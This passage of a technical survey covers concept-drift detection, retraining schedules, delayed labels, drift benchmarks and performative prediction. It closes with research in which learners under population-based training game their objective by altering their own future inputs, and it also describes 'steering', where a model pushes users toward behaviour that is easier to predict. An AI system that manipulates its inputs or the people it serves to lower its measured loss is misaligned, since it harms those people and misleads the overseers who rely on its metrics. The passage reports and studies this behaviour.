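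Model confidence is another common substitute for labels. Garg and colleagues use it in a method called Average Thresholded Confidence. Suppose a filter makes 80 errors on 1,000 labelled old messages. The engineer sets a confidence threshold so that exactly 80 of those messages fall below it. If 150 of 1,000 new messages fall below it, the method predicts an error rate of 15%. Across many shifts in image data, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes the share of messages below the threshold still matches the error rate on new data. The filter computes confidence from the inputs, so in case (c) its confidence would stay the same for every kind of message while its error rate more than doubled.

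*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* describes its method as tracking P(Y|X) "vicariously". The method monitors how many inputs fall in the region where the classifier is uncertain. This assumes that harmful changes alter that number, but case (c) does not.

Student-teacher methods, such as *STUDD* (2021), train a second model, the student, to imitate the predictions of the deployed model, the teacher, on the training data. After deployment, the detector uses the teacher's predictions in place of labels and tracks how often the student disagrees with them. More disagreement suggests that the inputs have moved to a region where the student never learned to copy the teacher. The method assumes that the teacher also tends to make errors there. If only P(Y|X) changes, both models give the same outputs as before, so the disagreement rate stays the same, however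 wrong they are.

Information from outside the data can also reveal a change. A company that rewrites its definition of spam knows that P(Y|X) has changed before any message arrives. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026), which proves the limit for image data, explicitly allows for such side information. Engineers can rely on it only if somebody announces the change, and spammers do not announce theirs. Where the model influences what happens next, engineers can also gather evidence by experimenting with its decisions.

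Auditing a small random sample gives the detector the labels it lacks. If staff label 50 random messages, they should find about 11 errors before the change in case (c) and about 29 after it. A rule that raises an alarm at 18 or more errors would detect the change more than 99% of the time and give a false alarm in about one audit out of 50. Staff would need far more labels to detect a small change, such as about 1,200 to detect a rise in the error rate from 22% to 25% four times out of five, with a 5% false-alarm rate. An audit depends on the sample being random and on the auditors applying the standard the model should now meet.

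Several methods try to reduce the need for labels. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) uses two stages. The first test flags possible drift without requesting labels, and the second requests labels to check it. This reduces false alarms, but if the first test uses only inputs or model confidence, a change like case (c) never triggers a request. Some labels should therefore come from random audits, even when the first test flags nothing.

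*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. In simulations where only P(Y|X) changed, adding the unlabelled examples made the test significantly more likely to detect the change. This is consistent with the limit, because the test still used new labels.

### Late labels

A change in P(Y|X) alone can't be detected until labels arrive. The total delay is the wait for labels plus the detector's own delay, and the wait for labels is often much longer. Suppose a filter handles 1,000 messages a day, and its error rate jumps from 10% to 30%. DDM, with its history of 900 messages, needs about 100 labelled messages from after the change to raise an alarm. If labels arrive at once, the alarm comes in under three hours, after about 20 extra errors. If they take two weeks, it comes after about 2,800 extra errors. A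 more sensitive detector could shorten that delay by at most a few hours.

Labels that arrive at different speeds cause a further problem. Customers may report a fraudulent card payment within days, while a bank might count a payment as legitimate only after 60 days without a complaint. The first labels for any week are therefore all fraud, and the model's error rate on them can be very different from its rate for the whole week. A detector that mixes these early labels with complete sets from other weeks may raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The bank can avoid this by waiting for all of a week's labels, or by comparing the early ones with the labels it had for earlier weeks after the same number of days.

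Audits shorten the wait for labels only when the answer already exists. A person can decide today whether a message is spam, but can't yet know whether a new loan will end in bankruptcy next year. Checking predictions against an early part of the outcome sometimes helps. Sanderink did this for a model that ranks stocks by their expected returns over the next 20 trading days, comparing the rankings with returns from only part of that period. In simulations on past data for at most 100 stocks, this method raised an alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of completed results.

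A lender could apply the same idea by watching for missed payments in a loan's first months. This works only if early results remain a good guide to final ones, and that relation can drift too. For example, if the lender starts to allow payment holidays, fewer borrowers will miss early payments even if just as many go bankrupt later.

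## Forgetting and retraining, with and without a detector

A model that follows a changing process has to forget some of its old data. A short memory keeps the data relevant but leaves fewer examples to average out noise. The best compromise depends on how fast the process changes.

### How much of the past to keep

Suppose a model estimates a mean that moves by d at every step, from measurements whose noise has variance s². If it averages the last n measurements, these are about n/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the true mean by about dn/2. The noise adds a variance of s²/n. The expected squared error is therefore about:

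error = d²n²/4 + s²/n

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, d²n/2 − s²/n², is zero:

best n = (2s²/d²)^(1/3)

With s = 1, the best window is 27 measurements if d is 0.01 and 126 if d is 0.001, so when drift is ten times slower, the best window is less than five times as long. The errors at these windows are 0.055 and 0.012, respectively. Using the 126-measurement window for the faster drift would raise the error about sevenfold, to 0.40, while using the 27-measurement window for the slower drift would only triple the error, to 0.037.

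Engineers rarely know d, but *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) shows that they can do almost as well without it. The analysis similarly splits the error of a general learning problem into a statistical part and a drift part. The statistical part shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the window length, and the drift part is the largest difference between the current distribution and any other in the window. The algorithm chooses the window from the data alone, and with high probability its error is essentially within a constant factor of the smallest total that any window could give.

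After a sudden but small change, discarding the older data can make an estimate worse. Suppose measurements with variance 1 have a stable mean for 1,000 measurements, the mean then jumps by 1, and ten more measurements arrive. The average of the ten new measurements has an expected squared error of 0.1, compared with 0.98 for the average of all 1,010. If the jump is only 0.1, the error is still 0.1 using the new measurements alone, but 0.011 using all 1,010. In that case, discarding the old data makes the estimate worse until about 110 new measurements have arrived. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) notes that the usual detectors signal a change but do not indicate how much new data reliable retraining needs.

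### Windows, schedules and alarms

A sliding window keeps the latest n examples and drops the rest. Fading instead reduces the weight of every example by a fixed percentage at each step. In the moving-mean example with d = 0.01, the best rate is about 7% a step, which halves a measurement's weight in about nine steps. The error with this rate is almost the same as with the best window. For a simple average, fading also saves memory, because the model stores only the current average.

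Periodic retraining fits a new model at fixed intervals, either on a recent window or on all the data so far. It needs no detector, but a sudden change can go uncorrected until the next retraining. Suppose a filter handles 1,000 messages a day, its developers retrain it every 30 days, and its error rate jumps from 10% to 30%. The next retraining will be 15 days away on average, so the filter will make about 3,000 extra errors. In the earlier example, DDM raised an alarm after 100 messages, or about 20 extra errors. But a filter trained on so few messages might be worse than the old one, so the real reduction in errors is smaller. If the model's decisions influence which data arrive, retraining on any schedule also changes the data available for later training.

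Paired Learners, a method described in Lu and colleagues' survey, avoids some of this risk by comparing two models. A stable model learns over a long period, and a reactive one learns from recent data. If the reactive model is often right where the stable one is wrong, it replaces the stable one. The method therefore tests whether a shorter memory improves predictions, rather than whether the data has changed in any way.

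Replacing the whole model is also wasteful if the change affects only some inputs. In an example from the same survey, inputs are spread evenly over a square with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 10, and the decision boundary moves from x₁ + x₂ = 8 to x₁ + x₂ = 9. Labels change only in the strip between the two lines, which contains 8.5% of the inputs, so the old examples outside it are still correct. Decision trees suit such cases because each branch covers one region. One decision tree algorithm, CVFDT, grows an alternative branch on recent data and replaces the old branch if the new one predicts better.

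### Ensembles that replace weak members

An ensemble can forget by dropping one member at a time. In Dynamic Weighted Majority, each member loses weight when it makes a mistake, and the ensemble drops it when its weight falls below a threshold. The ensemble adds a new member whenever its combined prediction is wrong. Lu and colleagues warn that it can add members too often, for instance during gradual drift.

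Adaptive Random Forest replaces members by using detectors. It works as follows:

1. Many Hoeffding trees learn from the same stream. Each tree uses a new example a random number of times, possibly zero, and considers only some of the features, so the trees differ from each other.
2. The trees vote on each prediction.
3. Each tree has a detector with two thresholds. When the tree's errors cross the lower one, the forest starts to grow a background tree, which learns but does not vote.
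4. If the errors cross the higher threshold, the background tree replaces the old one.

According to *Resource-aware Elastic Swap Random Forest for Evolving Data Streams* (2019), a standard implementation uses 100 trees by default, and in the worst case the forest has to store twice as many.

A false alarm does less damage in a forest than in a single model because it replaces only one tree. In the ten-tree forests that Minato and colleagues tested, some tree was replaced about every 170 examples even when nothing had changed. Having many detectors also speeds up the response. On average, the forest made its first replacement at least four times sooner than a single adaptive tree after a moderate change, and at least eight times sooner after a large one. But the earlier experiments with disabled parts showed that most of the recovery came from ordinary learning in the existing trees, so the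 forest's accuracy is only weak evidence that its detectors are useful.

Ensembles can also keep old models for recurring concepts. Learn++.NSE weights each member by its errors, especially those on the latest batch of data. A member that does badly loses influence but can regain it when its concept returns. As with the stored table rows that Wu and colleagues tested, keeping old models is worthwhile mainly when a new model would take a long time to learn the concept.

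### Updating on a compute budget

Updates cost computing time, energy or money. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, propose a rule that decides at each step whether to update a model while keeping the average cost near a limit. The rule tracks overspending as a debt Q. If an update costs c and the allowance is a per step, then:

Q at t+1 = max(0, Q at t + c − a) after an update

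Q at t+1 = max(0, Q at t − a) otherwise

The model updates when the estimated gain, multiplied by a constant V, exceeds a threshold that rises with the debt:

V × gain > c × Q + c²/2 − a × c

With c = 1 and a = 0.1, the model can update in one step out of ten on average. The threshold is 0.4 when there is no debt. An update raises it to 1.3, and each step without an update lowers it by 0.1 until it is back at 0.4. Two updates can therefore happen in quick succession, but only if the expected gain from the second is large.

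The true gain depends on future data, so Piaseczny and colleagues estimate it from how far the current loss exceeds the lowest so far and how much it has risen since the previous step. They prove that the average amount over budget approaches zero in the long run, even if drift continues at a bounded rate, but the proof assumes a perfect estimate of the gain.

The RCCDA paper tested its update rule on image classifiers for 250 steps, while images in new styles replaced the old ones. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, RCCDA reached 72.8% accuracy under sudden bursts of change, compared with 65.1% for periodic updates and 67.4% for a simpler rule that updated when the loss was unusually high. Under slow waves of change, RCCDA reached 67.0%, periodic updates 61.0% and the simpler rule 54.5%.

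Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, came to a much less favourable view of alarms after 3,933 runs with linear classifiers. Each stream allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and each new model took effect only after a delay. The following table shows accuracy after the drift began on artificial streams, for models that did not learn between retrainings:

| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
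|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error above a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Periodic retraining was clearly better under sudden and gradual drift. The error threshold ranked first under recurring drift, but its lead over periodic retraining was not statistically significant. Periodic retraining also had the highest average accuracy on network traffic and loan records.

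The error threshold triggered retraining too early, using 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the drift, while ADWIN triggered it too rarely, using only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. The threshold's false alarms are unsurprising because it was only about one standard deviation above the normal error rate. Dasari set it at 27% over the last 200 predictions, when the normal error rate was about 24%, and chance alone gives the error rate over that many predictions a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

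A longer delay before deployment raised the threshold policy's accuracy under sudden drift from 49.3% to 71.7%. No retraining could start while another was in progress, so the policy could not use up its whole budget before the drift. RCCDA's debt gives similar protection, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Delay can also harm scheduled retraining. With retraining due every 500 steps and a delay of 520 steps, every second retraining was skipped.

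When the linear model also learned from each new example, none of 54 comparisons between policies, including never retraining, showed a practically significant difference. Dasari defined this as a difference of more than two percentage points and a sufficiently large standardized effect. The result assumes that every label arrives immediately.

### The window dilemma

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) make a more basic objection to detectors in *The Window Dilemma*. They argue that the drift a detector reports depends on how it splits the data into windows, and may not match the change in the underlying process.

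In their example, a mean rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 steps, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. A detector cannot observe the distributions at the first and last steps directly, so it compares an older window with a newer one, and no split between the windows represents both distributions well. If it splits the data in the middle, the windows have means of about 2.5 and 7.5 and are much more spread out than the distribution at any single step. If it splits the data near the end, the newer window represents the current distribution well, but the older one mixes many different distributions.

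This example shows that windows distort the size and timing of a change, but not that they create it. Wherever the split falls, the two means differ by about 5, which is half the true gap but still evidence of drift. If the distribution had never changed, both windows would come from the same distribution at every split, so a properly calibrated test would rarely raise an alarm.

When a pattern recurs, whether a detector finds drift can depend on which periods it compares. Suppose 60% of the mail is spam on weekdays and 30% at weekends. A detector that compares one full week with the next finds no change, while one that compares Monday to Friday with the weekend finds a large one. Both results are correct, and the data do not show which comparison matters to the user.

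Gower-Winter and colleagues also call drift detection ill-posed, mainly because nobody can verify most alarms on real data. Researchers seldom know when real drift occurred, so they often treat better accuracy as evidence that a detector found it. This inference is invalid because a detector that raises alarms at useless moments still makes the model retrain on newer data, which can itself improve accuracy. Gower-Winter and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which detectors that fired more often tended to give better results, up to a point.

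Verification is difficult, but "ill-posed" is too strong a description in general. Random labelled samples from two periods can show that a model's error rate has changed, with a known risk of being wrong, though they usually cannot show exactly when or why it changed. A detector meant to protect accuracy only needs to show that updating the model is worth the resources it takes, which does not require a precise date for every change in the distribution.

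### Experiments on 11 data streams

Gower-Winter and colleagues compared 22 methods on 11 data streams to test whether detectors help in practice. The streams had 1,600 to 581,012 examples each and included electricity prices, forest cover, keystrokes, weather and two sets of insect recordings. Four detectors monitored naive Bayes and Hoeffding trees, which restarted from scratch after each alarm. Other versions of these two models restarted at fixed intervals, usually every 60 examples.

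The comparison also included three ordinary random forests. One learned only from the first 100 examples. The other two retrained every 50 to 5,000 examples, depending on the stream, one on the latest block of data and the other on all the data so far. Another competitor, Aggregated Mondrian Forest, learns from each example without a detector.

| Method | Detector | Median rank | Electricity | Covertype |
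|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Random Forest | Yes | 2 | 88.3% | 89.4% |
| Aggregated Mondrian Forest | No | 3 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Random forest, all past data | No | 3 | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Random forest, latest block | No | 4 | 81.9% | 78.1% |
| Naive Bayes with D3 | Yes | 9 | 86.6% | 76.2% |
| Hoeffding tree with DDM | Yes | 9 | 86.1% | 85.3% |
| Hoeffding tree | No | 13 | 80.2% | 79.7% |
| Random forest, trained once | No | 14 | 62.6% | 67.3% |
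| Naive Bayes | No | 17 | 76.3% | 56.6% |
| Repeat the last label | No | 22 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

The periodically retrained forests did well without any test for drift. The forest that kept all past data was the most accurate method on three streams, which suggests that old examples can remain useful for a long time. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than whether it reacts to drift.

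Their results do not show that detectors are useless, since the top-ranked method has a detector for every tree. The separate detectors were paired only with naive Bayes and Hoeffding trees, which were weaker learners than the forests, and often improved their accuracy. D3, in the version that uses a Hoeffding tree to tell old inputs from new ones, raised the accuracy of naive Bayes on all 11 streams and of the Hoeffding tree on nine. It also beat fixed restarts every 60 examples on seven streams with naive Bayes and on eight with the Hoeffding tree. That comparison somewhat favors D3, however, because 60 examples are too few for some tasks. On the insect recordings with sudden drift, which have six classes, the fixed restarts lowered the Hoeffding tree's accuracy from 54.9% to 40.0%.

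Adaptive Random Forest had an advantage too, because it could learn after every example while the ordinary forests waited for the next retraining. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same delayed updates for all the forests. Adaptive Random Forest's score fell from 89.4% to 69.7% on Covertype and from 72.8% to 63.3% on Rialto, a stream with ten classes. At least one of the two retrained forests now beat it on each of the 11 streams. This is good evidence for periodic retraining when labels arrive in batches, although no one can know in advance which of the two will do better on a new stream.

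### The same learner with and without alarms

None of these tests put a detector in charge of retraining an ordinary random forest. Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, did so on three classification datasets:

| Model | Never retrained | Retrained at every batch | Retrained on ADWIN alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
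| Random forest | 75.4% | 80.5% | 77.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.7% | 78.2% | 72.4% |
| Logistic regression | 75.4% | 76.3% | 77.0% |

Retraining the random forest at every batch was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than retraining it only after an alarm, but used an average of 12,493 training examples compared with 1,649. For logistic regression, retraining only after an alarm was slightly more accurate and used just 1,000 examples. Part of the forest's lower accuracy with alarms may be due to the amount of training data rather than the timing, because an alarm led to retraining on the current batch alone, while regular retraining used a window that could be longer.

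These streams also contain only one kind of drift, covariate shift. Cabrera Martin and colleagues made them by grouping examples with similar inputs and presenting one group after another. Old labels therefore stayed valid and the groups came back in a fixed order, so the results may not carry over to real concept drift.

*Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, November 2026) tested models on streams in which P(Y|X) did change. The test used 500 short streams generated from each of four artificial sources, with one sudden change in each stream. Three types of model learned from every example and restarted whenever a detector raised an alarm. For comparison, one version of each model never restarted and another restarted exactly at the true change.

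Restarting clearly helped on the source with the most severe change, where labels flipped. On SEA, where the change was mild, even the perfectly timed restart was about as accurate as no restart. The SEA result matches the calculation for the jump of 0.1, where discarding old data removed a small bias but added a lot of noise. It also agrees with the theorem in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* that even a perfect detector may not give the highest accuracy.

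False alarms were associated with more prediction errors in 26 of 36 combinations of source, model and detector, and with fewer in two. Later detection was associated with more errors in 23 combinations and with fewer in three. These are only correlations, and a hard-to-predict stream could cause both more alarms and more errors. The comparison with perfectly timed restarts avoids this problem.

### When a detector is worth its cost

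If retraining takes little compute and labels arrive regularly, frequent retraining is a good default. A detector is easier to justify when retraining takes a lot of compute. On the Electricity stream, which contains only 45,312 examples, a forest that retrains on all past data every 50 examples processes about 20 million training examples in total. A large model that takes days to train cannot be retrained that often.

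Scarce labels are a second reason to use a detector, but only some detectors save labels. Cabrera Martin and colleagues count labelling among the costs of regular retraining, yet ADWIN needed the label of every example to track the model's errors, so it saved computation but no labels. A detector that monitors inputs can save labels, though it still needs the random audits described earlier.

Detectors can also help staff diagnose a problem, as in the earlier example of a bank's fraud team. To support diagnosis, an alarm should include where the data changed and by how much. Lu and colleagues found that all the detectors they reviewed can identify when a change occurs, but only a few can locate the affected inputs. Gower-Winter and colleagues do not call detection pointless either, and want research to move towards providing this kind of information.

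### Flawed benchmarks and a proposed replacement

Some popular datasets are poor tests of adaptation. On Covertype, repeating the last label gave 91.4% accuracy, more than any trained model. On Electricity, the same method gave 84.8%, more than both retrained forests. Neighbouring examples in these streams usually have the same label, so a model can score well by forgetting nearly everything. Restarting naive Bayes every 60 examples gave 86.3% on Electricity, compared with 82.4% when DDM triggered the restarts. An improvement on Electricity is therefore weak evidence that a detector has found drift.

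Uneven classes can also make accuracy misleading. On the Ozone stream, Adaptive Random Forest had 92.3% accuracy, the same as always predicting the more common class. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.04, where 1 is perfect. But kappa does not correct for the tendency of consecutive labels to be the same. On Covertype, repeating the last label still had the highest kappa, at 0.86.

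Dasari recommends checking a dataset before using it to compare retraining policies. The task must be learnable, the data must change over time, and the change must make an unchanged model worse. Three of five candidate datasets failed at least one of these checks. In one set of card payments, 190 of 428 features had shifted between the first and second halves, but the model's accuracy did not consistently fall. In a set of pump readings, accuracy was above 99.97% before and after the drift, so no policy could improve on another.

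The benchmark that Iovine and colleagues proposed in November 2026 addresses a further problem, which is that researchers count alarms differently. It uses streams with known changes and sets a maximum delay. The first alarm within that delay is a correct detection, later ones within it are repeats, and an alarm at any other time is false. The overall score is:

score = share of changes found × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − average delay / maximum delay)

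The share of false alarms excludes repeated alarms. A detector that finds eight of ten changes, raises two false alarms and has an average delay of a quarter of the maximum scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.48.

All detectors monitor the same simple classifier, Sliding Heatmap, so that their results are comparable. It divides the inputs into a grid and predicts the most common label among recent examples in the same cell. Its memory holds a fixed number of examples, so old data disappear at a known rate after a sudden change. The maximum delay equals the length of this memory.

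These rules make scores easier to interpret, but a high score does not mean that a detector will improve a deployed model. The score does not penalize repeated alarms, although each one may trigger another restart. Vaquet and Hinder found that more alarms close to a real change were associated with more prediction errors in 12 of 29 combinations and with fewer in two. The score also does not account for the length of stable periods, so two false alarms count the same in 1,000 examples as in a million.

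To measure how much an alarm's timing helps, it must be compared with updating the same learner equally often at random times. Piaseczny and colleagues did this with updates in about 10% of steps. On PACS under sudden bursts of drift, their rule reached 72.8% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for random timing. On images of digits that changed in slow waves, their rule reached 65.0% and random timing 63.6%, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

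## Drift caused by the model's own predictions

A model's predictions can change the data that follow. If a hospital's model predicts that a patient is likely to return soon after discharge, staff may arrange extra care, which may keep the patient well. The previous section's experiments did not include this effect, because their streams would have changed in the same way whichever model was in use.

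### Exogenous and model-induced drift

A counterfactual question separates the two causes of drift: would the change have occurred if nobody had used the model? Exogenous drift would have occurred anyway. Model-induced drift, also called performative drift, results from the model's predictions or from decisions based on them. If P_with and P_without are the distributions with and without the model in use, the definitions are:

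exogenous drift: P_without at t₁ ≠ P_without at t₀

model-induced drift: P_with at t₁ ≠ P_without at t₁

Suppose 30% of patients with a certain diagnosis return to hospital within a month. Two years later, the patients are older on average, which would have raised the rate to 35%, but the model's warnings have reduced it to 25%. Exogenous drift added 5 percentage points and model-induced drift removed 10. The hospital sees only the net fall of 5 points. If the warnings had removed only 5 points, the rate would have stayed at 30% and the hospital would have seen no drift.

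Either cause can produce covariate shift or real concept drift. Three of the following examples come from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025). *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* mentions the new treatment as a cause.

| | Covariate shift | Real concept drift |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | The population ages, and patients of a given age have the same risk as before | A new treatment lowers the risk for the same kind of patient |
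| Model-induced | A triage system changes which patients arrive | A readmission warning leads to care that prevents the readmission |

As with hidden contexts, ageing may be real concept drift for a model that does not include age.

People who try to get a more favourable prediction also cause model-induced drift. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) describes research on such behaviour as assuming covariate shift. That assumption does not fit the usual example of loan applicants who change their records without becoming any more likely to repay. If applicants with five credit lines close two of them, having three lines no longer implies the same risk as before, so P(Y|X) has changed.

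Whether drift would have happened without the model also depends on how much influence the model has. Spammers would rewrite their messages to get past the largest email providers' filters even if a small company switched off its own. For the small company, this drift is exogenous, even though the large providers' filters caused it.

### Performative prediction and repeated retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe model-induced drift with a distribution map D(θ). For a model with parameters θ, D(θ) is the joint distribution of inputs and labels that results from using that model. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

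PR(θ) = E[ L(Y, f_θ(X)) ], with (X,Y) drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the data. Ordinary retraining ignores the second effect. It collects data under the current model and finds the parameters that fit them best:

θ_next = the θ that minimizes E[ L(Y, f_θ(X)) ], with (X,Y) drawn from D(θ_current)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

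Suppose that a model publishes a single number θ as its forecast of an average price, and that the forecast moves the actual average to 10 + eθ. Under squared error, the best forecast for a set of data is its mean, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + eθ:

| Retrainings | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 | e = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
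| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 | 6.25 |
| Limit | 20 | None | 6.67 |

With e = 0.5, a forecast of 20 is stable because it makes the average 20, and each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20. With e = 1.2, the forecasts grow without limit because each retraining moves them 20% further from the stable point, which is −50. With a negative e, a lower forecast raises the average, as when a prediction of light traffic attracts drivers to a road.

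Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β, where the three constants have these meanings:

- ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum as the parameters change. It must be greater than zero, a condition called strong convexity.
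- β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move by one unit.

If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, and the best-fitting parameters move by at most ε × β/γ. When this product is below 1, each retraining shrinks the model's distance from the stable point to at most ε × β/γ times its previous value. For squared error in the example, β/γ is 1 and ε is |e|, so retraining converges if e is between −1 and 1.

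The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not cover most neural networks.

Decisions based on a threshold violate the condition on ε, because a tiny change in the prediction can have a large effect. Suppose a certain kind of patient has a 30% risk of readmission without follow-up care and 10% with it, and staff arrange follow-up when the predicted risk is at least 20%. The first model predicts 30%, so these patients get follow-up and only 10% return. A model retrained on those outcomes predicts 10%, so the follow-up stops and 30% return. The predictions keep alternating, and no stable prediction exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that retraining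 can quickly become unstable when D(θ) is not continuous.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses the term "naive model replacement" for replacing a model with one trained on data that the old model influenced. Scotland's health service faces this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admission for almost the entire population. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained the fourth version on records from 2013 to 2018. During those years, general practitioners could already see patients' scores from the third version. If they prevented admissions among patients with high scores, the new version will underestimate the risk of similar patients who get no extra help.

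### Stable predictions and optimal predictions

In the price example, the stable forecast is also optimal. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal forecasts can differ, and the same mathematics applies to a video site where half the visitors are sports fans. The site predicts that sports fans will watch a certain video with probability 0.5 + θ and other visitors with probability 0.5 − θ. Because the site displays the video according to its predictions, the actual probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ for sports fans and 0.3 − 0.2θ for other visitors.

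| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Predicted probability for fans | 75% | 83% |
| Actual probability for fans | 75% | 77% |
| Expected squared error | 0.188 | 0.183 |

The optimal model has a lower error than the stable model, even though its probabilities are wrong, because its more extreme predictions push visitors towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call this "steering", as opposed to learning. On the data produced by deploying the stable model, the optimal model would have an error of 0.194, compared with the stable model's 0.188. Steering then lowers the optimal model's error by 0.011.

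Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never show that another model would be better. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which this can cause serious harm. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%. These patients therefore die without it, and after retraining the model predicts a 0% chance of survival.

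That prediction is stable and, for these patients, has no error, so it is also optimal by the definition above. Neither stability nor optimality means that the patients are better off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines such cases, in which a model harms patients while its measured performance stays good, so a detector that monitors errors would raise no alarm.

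A prediction can also lead people to prevent the outcome it forecasts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond in time, many of the predicted emergencies do not occur, and the model seems to overestimate the risk. A hospital that judged the model by accuracy alone might switch it off even though it works.

### Partially performative prediction

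The distribution map has no place for exogenous drift, because using the same model again must always produce the same distribution. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, published in June, add an outside component P_t that changes over time and does not depend on the model:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α) × D(θ) + α × P_t

The number α is the share of the data that comes from outside, and it may also vary over time. Lee and Zrnic prove that each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − α) × εβ/γ, so outside data weaken the feedback.

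In the price example with e = 1.2, suppose that half of the data come from an outside source with a mean of 10. Each retraining replaces θ with 0.5 × (10 + 1.2θ) + 0.5 × 10, or 10 + 0.6θ. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 10, 16, 19.6 and 21.8, and they approach 25. Any fixed outside share α above one sixth gives convergence, because (1 − α) × 1.2 is then below 1.

However, the stable point now moves whenever the outside mean does. If that mean rises by 1 in each round, the stable point rises by 1.25, because the feedback amplifies the outside change. Each retraining removes 40% of the gap between the forecast and the stable point, but the stable point keeps rising, so the forecast ends up about 3.1 below its current value.

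Lee and Zrnic also bound the total extra loss from retraining, compared with using each round's stable model. Under their conditions, this loss is at most a constant multiple of the starting distance from the stable point plus the total distance the stable point travels. The constant grows as the feedback approaches the strength at which retraining diverges. If the stable point moves at a steady rate, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which fits the permanent lag in the example. The stable models used for comparison may themselves be far from optimal.

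Researchers tested retraining on simulated reactions to a credit-scoring model, using features fitted to real records. When the outside component changed at random in every round, rapidly shrinking the outside share gave the smallest extra loss. When the outside component stayed fixed, the ranking reversed, and using only outside data gave the best result. Outside data make retraining more stable, but they make it more accurate only if they are fairly steady.

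### Learners that gain by changing their own inputs

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined whether training can favour models because of the drift they cause, rather than causing drift only as a side effect. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean drift that results from an algorithm's own behaviour. For example, a news site's recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

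In one supervised test, a learner receives no inputs and predicts two random targets, each with a mean of zero. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other has no variance at the next step. If both targets normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first target adds about 0.25 to the error on that target but eliminates the error of 1 on the other, for a total of about 1.25.

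Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost always passed the test by keeping their predictions near zero. Each update lowers only the current loss, and the benefit of a prediction above 0.5 comes one step later.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 has a lower error at later steps, so the outer loop copies it. With large populations, learners often failed the test, even though the loss function hadn't changed. Failures were more common when the loop made replacements more often.

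This behavior may also have causes other than an outer loop. In a related test, Krueger and colleagues set Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to ignore future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, it still mostly chose the action that sacrificed present reward for future reward. This happened only with a particular starting condition.

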